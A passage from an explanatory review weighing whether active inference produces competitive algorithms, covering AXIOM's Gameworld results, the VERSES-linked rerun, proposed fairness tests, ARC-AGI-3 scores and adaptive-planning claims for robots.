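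Heins and colleagues explain that the information term can lower the score because collisions are rare at first, so the agent expects to learn a lot from them and collides several times on purpose. On Explode, the term affects behaviour only for the first few hundred steps. The agent without the term gets the best score on Cross, −7, because it stops trying to cross the road after a few collisions, which avoids penalties but also gives up any chance of reaching the other side.

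Merging matters much more. Without it, AXIOM's score falls from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. In both games, the player moves freely around the screen and has to apply what it learned in one place to others. On Cross, merging lowers the score. Once the clusters for moving up safely have merged into one familiar cluster, the information term leads the agent towards cars of different colours instead of the top of the screen. Heins and colleagues leave open at what point in learning the agent should start merging.

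Even without merging, AXIOM beats the better baseline by 66 points on Gold and 42 on Hunt, most likely because its designers built in the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same type behave alike, and that they move in straight lines until they meet something. Another variant supports this explanation, since the mean score rose in nine of ten games when Heins and colleagues tuned the interaction radius for each game instead of letting the agent learn how distance matters. However, they did not give BBF or DreamerV3 the same slots as input, so their results cannot separate the benefit of knowing about objects from the benefit of learning by Bayesian clustering.

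Most of these components do not come from the free energy principle. Zoubin Ghahramani and Hinton described switching linear models in 1996, and growing mixtures are a standard tool of Bayesian statistics. Bayesian model reduction is more closely tied to the principle and clearly improves the results, but Friston and his collaborators developed it to analyze brain scans. The information term is the component most specific to active inference. It can help little in these games because Heins and colleagues designed them so that learning would not depend on difficult exploration, and they expect the term to matter more where it does. The pendulum and mountain-car results of Nuijten and de Vries support that expectation for a different planner, since an agent without information terms never reached the goal.

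Another advantage is that AXIOM's clusters are readable. Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object halfway through some runs, which made AXIOM treat familiar objects as new types. Its score often dropped and then recovered. They could prevent the drop by making AXIOM ignore colour when identifying types in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to distinguish the objects, but this did not help in Fruits, where fruits and rocks have the same shape. BBF appeared unaffected by the colour change, perhaps because it had not yet learned much.

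### Games that match the priors

Such agents are usually tested on a collection of Atari games, often limited to 100,000 steps, but the developers' blog post gives several reasons for avoiding this test. Researchers cannot easily change the colours, objects or physics of an Atari game to see how an agent reacts. Some games also hide important information. In Kaboom!, the penalty for missed bombs shows up only in a counter that changes much later, and in Pong the ball periodically disappears. An agent would need special fixes or a value function to handle these quirks, which have little to do with learning about objects.

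These are good reasons to build a controlled test, but they also point to AXIOM's limits. Delayed penalties and hidden objects are common outside arcade games, and an agent that plans 32 steps ahead without a value function cannot account for anything later. Gameworld 10k removes these difficulties by design, and its games match the assumptions built into AXIOM almost exactly. Their objects are single-coloured shapes that move in piecewise-linear paths and affect each other only at close range, with at most one interaction per frame, and the reward follows immediately.

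The developers themselves write in the blog post that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment" between its assumptions and the games. The paper names the engineered priors as its main limitation and proposes methods that would discover them from data, which it describes as necessary for Atari or Minecraft. The experiment therefore shows how much faster an agent can learn when its assumptions are right, but not how AXIOM would perform when they are only partly right, which is the usual situation for an engineer.

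### Validation and later work

VERSES AI advertised AXIOM as beating Google DeepMind's best models. In a summary for general readers, the company reported a normalised score of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, and said that AXIOM needed 3,175 steps to become competent while DreamerV3 needed 24,207. The figure of 24,207 cannot come from the 10,000-step runs alone. The company also said in the summary that an independent laboratory had validated the results.

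That validation is *Verses’ AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), a seven-page report by the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics. The title page lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, and the report does not disclose who paid for it. The report reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games with ten seeds each. Its scores for AXIOM, including 190 on Gold and 209 on Hunt, are nearly the same as the published ones, so the published results are reproducible. AXIOM took 475 milliseconds per step on average, less than half as long as DreamerV3. On the crowded road of Cross, it took 857 milliseconds, almost as long as DreamerV3's 982.

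The rerun also confirmed AXIOM's weaknesses. DreamerV3 had higher means on Cross, Drive and Impact. Deshpande and colleagues describe DreamerV3's advantage on Drive and Impact as within 1 per cent, but their table gives differences of 10 and 16 points. They measured learning speed by counting the steps until an agent first reached AXIOM's final level of reward, a criterion that a few lucky points at the start can evidently satisfy. On Gold, DreamerV3 met it in three runs after an average of 27 steps, too early to have learned anything, and its average total there was −18. They did not rerun BBF, test other games or vary the assumptions behind the benchmark, so their report supports the accuracy of the numbers but doesn't show that AXIOM is useful elsewhere.

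No group without ties to VERSES appears to have published a replication of AXIOM, and no later version with results on a standard benchmark seems to exist. VERSES AI's *Active Inference Research* page lists a robotics project on Habitat, a simulated household benchmark from Meta, but that project used a different system. In November 2025, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, two of whom worked at VERSES, cited AXIOM in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* as evidence that structured models can compete with neural ones. They also called learning structure and parameters together at scale the "core outstanding challenge" and wrote that current methods, which grow both step by step, remain limited in scale. They wrote that AXIOM still needed tests in environments with more dimensions.

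### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES AI was a publicly traded company that sold, or hoped to sell, Genius, software for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. It made its case to the public partly with benchmarks. In early 2025, it announced human-level play on Atari games and a win over the language model DeepSeek R1 at the code-breaking game Mastermind, and in June it added the Gameworld results.

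A year later, on 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end all its AI research and development and look for other business. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of product development, and the time needed to reach the market and earn revenue. David Scott said the company already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he became interim chief executive in February. Four months of attempts to raise money, merge with a partner or sell assets had failed. The president and the chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages. Friston also resigned, and the company gave no reason.

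None of the stated reasons concerns the accuracy of AXIOM or the soundness of active inference. A competitor with a worse method but more capital might have survived. The reason most relevant to the method is the state of product development, which suggests that VERSES had not turned its research into a product that customers would soon pay for. Even this is weak evidence, since it is unclear from the announcement whether the algorithms, the software or the management caused the delay.

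The closure matters more for AXIOM's future development. Extending AXIOM to richer images, delayed rewards and priors learned from data would take years, and the company with the strongest interest in funding that work has stopped. Heins and colleagues published the code for both the agent and the ten games, so other groups can still test AXIOM on problems its designers did not choose.

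## What a competitive result would have to show

Predictive coding nearly matches backpropagation on ImageNet, AXIOM beats two strong agents in six of its ten games, and the planner that Nuijten and de Vries published in November 2026 learns control problems within ten episodes. But each team chose its own test conditions, and some of those conditions made success easier. A convincing case that the free energy principle leads to competitive algorithms would need results that hold without such advantages.

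### Seven tests

Each test below rules out a different way of getting a good result for the wrong reason.

1. Someone else designed the benchmark. People who build their own benchmark tend to choose problems that suit their method, often without meaning to. AXIOM's games, for example, contain single-coloured objects that move in straight lines, as its model assumes.
2. The opponents get equal tuning and equal prior knowledge. An agent may lose only because of a badly chosen learning rate, or because it has to learn what the other team wrote into its program. A fair comparison of AXIOM's learning rule with DreamerV3's would give both agents the same list of objects.
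3. Data and compute match, because extra data or computation can hide a weaker method. Predictive coding took 12 times as long as backpropagation to train on ImageNet. In that time, backpropagation could have trained twelve such networks and averaged their predictions, which would probably have widened its small lead.
4. An ablation removes only the ingredient specific to active inference. Otherwise an ordinary component may have produced the result. For a planner, the ingredient is the information term. Deleting it may leave an agent that does not explore at all, so a further version should put a different exploration bonus in its place.
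5. A curve shows performance improving as data, model size and compute grow. Suppose method A starts with an error of 30 per cent and method B with 20 per cent. If every tenfold increase in compute halves A's error but reduces B's by only a tenth, two increases bring A to 7.5 per cent and B to 16.2. A comparison at the smallest size would favour the wrong method.
6. An outside group repeats the result. This guards against coding errors, lucky seeds and selective reporting. The rerun of AXIOM by Soothsayer Analytics (2025) only partly qualifies, because of its tie to VERSES.
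7. The principle suggested an algorithmic choice that other approaches had not. Without this test, the principle could take credit for any method that someone later describes in its terms. Deep predictive coding offers a possible example. If precisions learned by minimising free energy, instead of set by hand as in the work of Qi and colleagues, let deep networks overtake backpropagation, the principle would deserve credit.

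A method that passed every test except the last would be useful, but its success would not support the principle. *Distributional Active Inference* is close to such a method. It does well on other people's benchmarks but has no expected free energy (EFE) term to ablate.

| Test | Predictive coding | November 2026 planner | AXIOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark | Pass: standard image datasets | Pass, on four small classic problems | Fail: its own team built the games |
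| Equal tuning and knowledge | Mostly: both methods train the same networks | Partial: PETS had smaller networks than in its published design | Fail: only AXIOM had built-in assumptions about objects |
| Matched data and compute | Fail on compute: 7 to 12 times slower on ImageNet | Partial: same data, different retraining schedules | Partial: same number of steps, different image sizes |
| Ablation | Doubtful: free energy often rises in the ImageNet network | Partial: the information terms matter, but no other bonus replaced them | Fail: most scores rise without the information term |
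| Scaling curve | Partial: newer variants train deep networks, with little evidence of gains from depth | Fail: its designers say it does not show scaling | Fail: no results on harder benchmarks |
| Outside replication | Pass: several groups train such networks | None yet | Partial: one rerun, with a tie to VERSES |
| New choice from the principle | Fail: Rao and Ballard's model came first | Partial: the designers added the information terms as priors | Partial: Bayesian model reduction, from brain imaging |

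None of the three passes every test, but some of the missing experiments would be easy to run. Nuijten and de Vries could test their planner with the ensemble-disagreement bonus they added to PETS. Anyone could run AXIOM's public code on another group's games and give the baselines the same object detector. Predictive coding has a harder problem, because the best-understood way to scale it to large networks is to make it compute the same gradient as backpropagation.

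Some supporters also see a gap between promise and results. Maxwell Ramstead, who has defended the principle against several of its critics, gave a talk about it in September. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), he said he would discuss both the principle's uses and the ways it "has yet to live up to the hype".

### ARC-AGI-3 as a current bar

VERSES wrote that AXIOM's games had "direct, strong relevance" to solving ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, but gave no score for AXIOM on it. The benchmark suits active inference unusually well. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, an agent has to explore, build a model of its surroundings and work out the goal without instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026)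 write that the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions.

Actions used to gather information also lower the score. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) gives the formula, which divides the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the agent needs and squares the result, up to a cap. If a person completes a level in 20 actions, an agent that explores for 20 actions and then plays a perfect 20-action solution scores (20/40)² = 25 per cent. The human baseline also includes exploration, because it comes from people seeing the game for the first time. A good agent has to judge when another experiment is worth the extra actions, which is the decision that EFE is supposed to handle.

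The leading general-purpose models improved very quickly on this benchmark. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) report how November's models scored on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the competition for programs that run offline, which Tufa Labs won in December.

Three systems with links to active inference also report results:

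- Liew's agent, AERA, explores until a small language model seems sure of the rules, then plans. It estimates the model's uncertainty from the length of the text in which the model describes what it does not know. It solved 4 of the 25 public games, and in one of them it won with its first action, just after the software had logged an error. Liew also says that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, can solve all 25.
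- AIX Global Innovations' *ARC AGI BENCHMARK* reports that its product Seed IQ, which the company describes as minimising free energy, solved the three games available before the launch.
- Oliveira (2026), in *F3-AGI v4.0*, tested an active-inference agent on five home-made games inspired by ARC-AGI-3. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, a much older benchmark of static puzzles, the system solved 57 of 400 tasks.

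| System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best leading model, March 2026 | Semi-private games, verified | 0.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private games, verified | 7.78% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Standard setup | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | Standard setup | 79% |
| Tufa Labs, December | Offline competition | 72.56% |
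| AERA | 25 public games | 21% |
| Seed IQ | 3 public games, after one became harder | 95% |
| F3-AGI v4.0 | 5 games of its designer's own | 89% |

The last three scores are not comparable with the others, and no active-inference system appears to have a verified score on games its designers could not see. Liew scored 30 per cent in the official competition, but instead of AERA used a program that searches through sequences of actions.

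Even scores on the same games can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. An active-inference agent with a good memory could therefore beat a language model without one mostly because of the memory.

Several other systems seek information without EFE. *Tycho* (2026) builds explicit models of a game and uses them to decide what to find out next. Zeng and colleagues have a language model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against past observations and use it to plan. They report 99 per cent on the public games, although they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents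 that test hypotheses with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Their best score on the competition's public leaderboard was 75.56.

Defenders of active inference can fairly object that these systems start with a language model trained on a large part of what people have written. An agent without pretraining has much less prior knowledge, so the comparison is unfair to it by the standard of equal knowledge. Researchers could either rank agents without pretraining separately or build both agents on the same language model and change only how they choose their experiments. Frieder's system would be a practical starting point for the second approach, because it uses an open model and runs on one graphics processor within nine hours. If an agent that chose its experiments by expected information gain needed fewer actions than the other on unseen games, the result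 would directly support EFE.

### World-model agents as opponents

For agents that learn from their own experience, DreamerV3 is still the natural minimum baseline, and no active-inference agent has shown gains from larger models similar to DreamerV3's. Because DreamerV3 dates from 2023, a new comparison should also include a recent descendant such as R2-Dreamer. For tasks with clear rewards and no world model to learn, the distributional methods that Akgül and colleagues tested against are suitable baselines.

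A robotics result would need different baselines. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reviews two. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns a world model from video and a little robot data, then plans in unfamiliar surroundings without a task-specific reward. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 follows instructions using images of intermediate goals generated by a world model. Hashash and colleagues object that V-JEPA 2 needs computationally demanding planning before every action, and that π0.7 can combine familiar tasks but fails in situations outside its training. Both objections can be tested, and an active-inference robot would have to do better on both points.

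### Few interactions, calibrated beliefs and low energy use

Proponents can argue that accuracy and total reward are the wrong measures. Kaul and colleagues write that the usual control benchmarks suit reinforcement learning but do not directly test exploration or planning under uncertainty. This is a good reason to add benchmarks that do, as long as strong competing methods are tested on them too.

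Learning from few interactions is the easiest of these claims to test, because ARC-AGI-3 already measures it. Competition on that benchmark is strong, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. For agents without pretraining, a suitable test would be to compare them with BBF and a current version of Dreamer on the Atari games, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

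The falling-ball game of Kaul and colleagues could test calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its accuracy. Their agent works well under heavy noise if it has an accurate estimate of its sensor noise, but otherwise it can give bad observations too much weight. A test could change the noise without warning, then score both the agent's catches and its forecasts of where the ball will land. The comparison should be with a reinforcement-learning agent that has a memory and was trained on the same range of noise. For image classifiers, the method to beat is IVON, which already gives well-calibrated predictions on ImageNet.

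Claims about energy use should rest on measurements of electricity. Oliveira's system limits its own activity with a "virtual ATP" budget, named after the molecule that supplies cells with energy, but according to the paper, this budget counts computations, not electricity. The system takes an average of 1.62 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, but solves only one puzzle in seven. A fair test would compare its joules per solved task with those of a compressed neural network, on the same machine and at the same success rate. The network should be compressed because compression has become very effective. Frieder fitted a language model with 176 billion parameters onto a single graphics processor by removing parts of it and storing others with three bits per weight.

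### Adapting during operation

Hashash and colleagues, who include Friston, make the most ambitious recent claim about adaptation. They present active inference as a test-time scaling law for robots and other physical agents. In machine learning, this term usually refers to a measured relationship between the computation a trained model spends on a problem and the quality of its answer. Their law is instead a rule for changing a policy:

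π′(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(−γ θ Q(a, s))

Here π₀ is the trained policy, Q(a, s) is the surprise the agent expects after action a, and γ is its confidence in its planning. θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how surprising the present situation is. In familiar situations θ is close to 0, and the agent follows its trained policy.

Suppose a car's trained policy prefers accelerating to braking by 4 to 1. In the paper's simulation, γ is 0.5 and θ reaches 0.29. With these values, braking becomes the more likely action only if the expected surprise of accelerating is at least ln 4 / (0.5 × 0.29) = 9.6 nats higher than that of braking. The formula does not include the amount of computation, so the rule does not predict how much better the car would drive if it simulated a thousand futures instead of ten.

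The definition of Q is also insufficient on its own. Hashash and colleagues define the expected surprise of a plan as the entropy of its predicted observations. If the car's model predicts a crash with certainty, this entropy is zero, so the term provides no incentive to brake. In the simulation, that incentive comes from a preference against collisions, which enters through EFE.

The test of the rule used a simulated world with 64 states and three actions. During training, pedestrians crossed only when the cars had a red light. In the test, a pedestrian crossed while the cars had a green light. Q-learning completed 3 per cent of the test episodes and Bayesian reinforcement learning 5 per cent, while the new method stopped for the pedestrian and completed all of them. The new method planned only when surprise was high, so it took 36 per cent fewer planning steps than the Bayesian method.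 This figure doesn't measure savings in time or energy.

The experiment shows that a sudden rise in surprise can be a useful signal to stop and plan. But it tests only one kind of unexpected event, and the results don't show how performance changes with computation. The Bayesian method's failure is also puzzling, because it planned with a model and had the same training data and rewards. Testing a version of the new method that scores actions by EFE at every step would show whether the surprise signal does more than save computation.

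Hashash and colleagues also had the car meet the same jaywalker in 50 episodes. Its probability of braking rose from 0.3 to 0.92, but they did not plot a competing agent's learning for comparison. A stronger test would introduce many kinds of change during operation, such as ice, a broken sensor or a new traffic rule, and measure how much reward each agent loses before it recovers. It should also vary the number of simulated futures to produce a scaling curve. The competing agents should include a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps training and a language-model agent that keeps notes, as Frieder's does.

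### Robots with tight resources

De Vries makes the engineering case for using the free energy principle in robots with little time, power or computing capacity, but he offers no benchmark comparisons. He starts from RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers want a humanoid team to beat the human world champions by mid-century. He thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat today's best humanoid robots, and that improving current kinds of control and learning algorithms may not be enough to close the gap. The gap does not show which method would close it, because toddlers also have better bodies than the robots and years of practice.

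RoboCup could provide the test. In the 2025 humanoid final that De Vries describes, both teams used the same model of robot, the Booster T1, so the hardware was matched. An active-inference team could play against the champions' software on these robots at full processing power, then at a half and a quarter, with random delays in the sensor data. De Vries predicts that an agent based on message passing will get worse only gradually as resources shrink. If his team lost at full power but won at a quarter, that would be good evidence for his case, which an ordinary tournament would never reveal.
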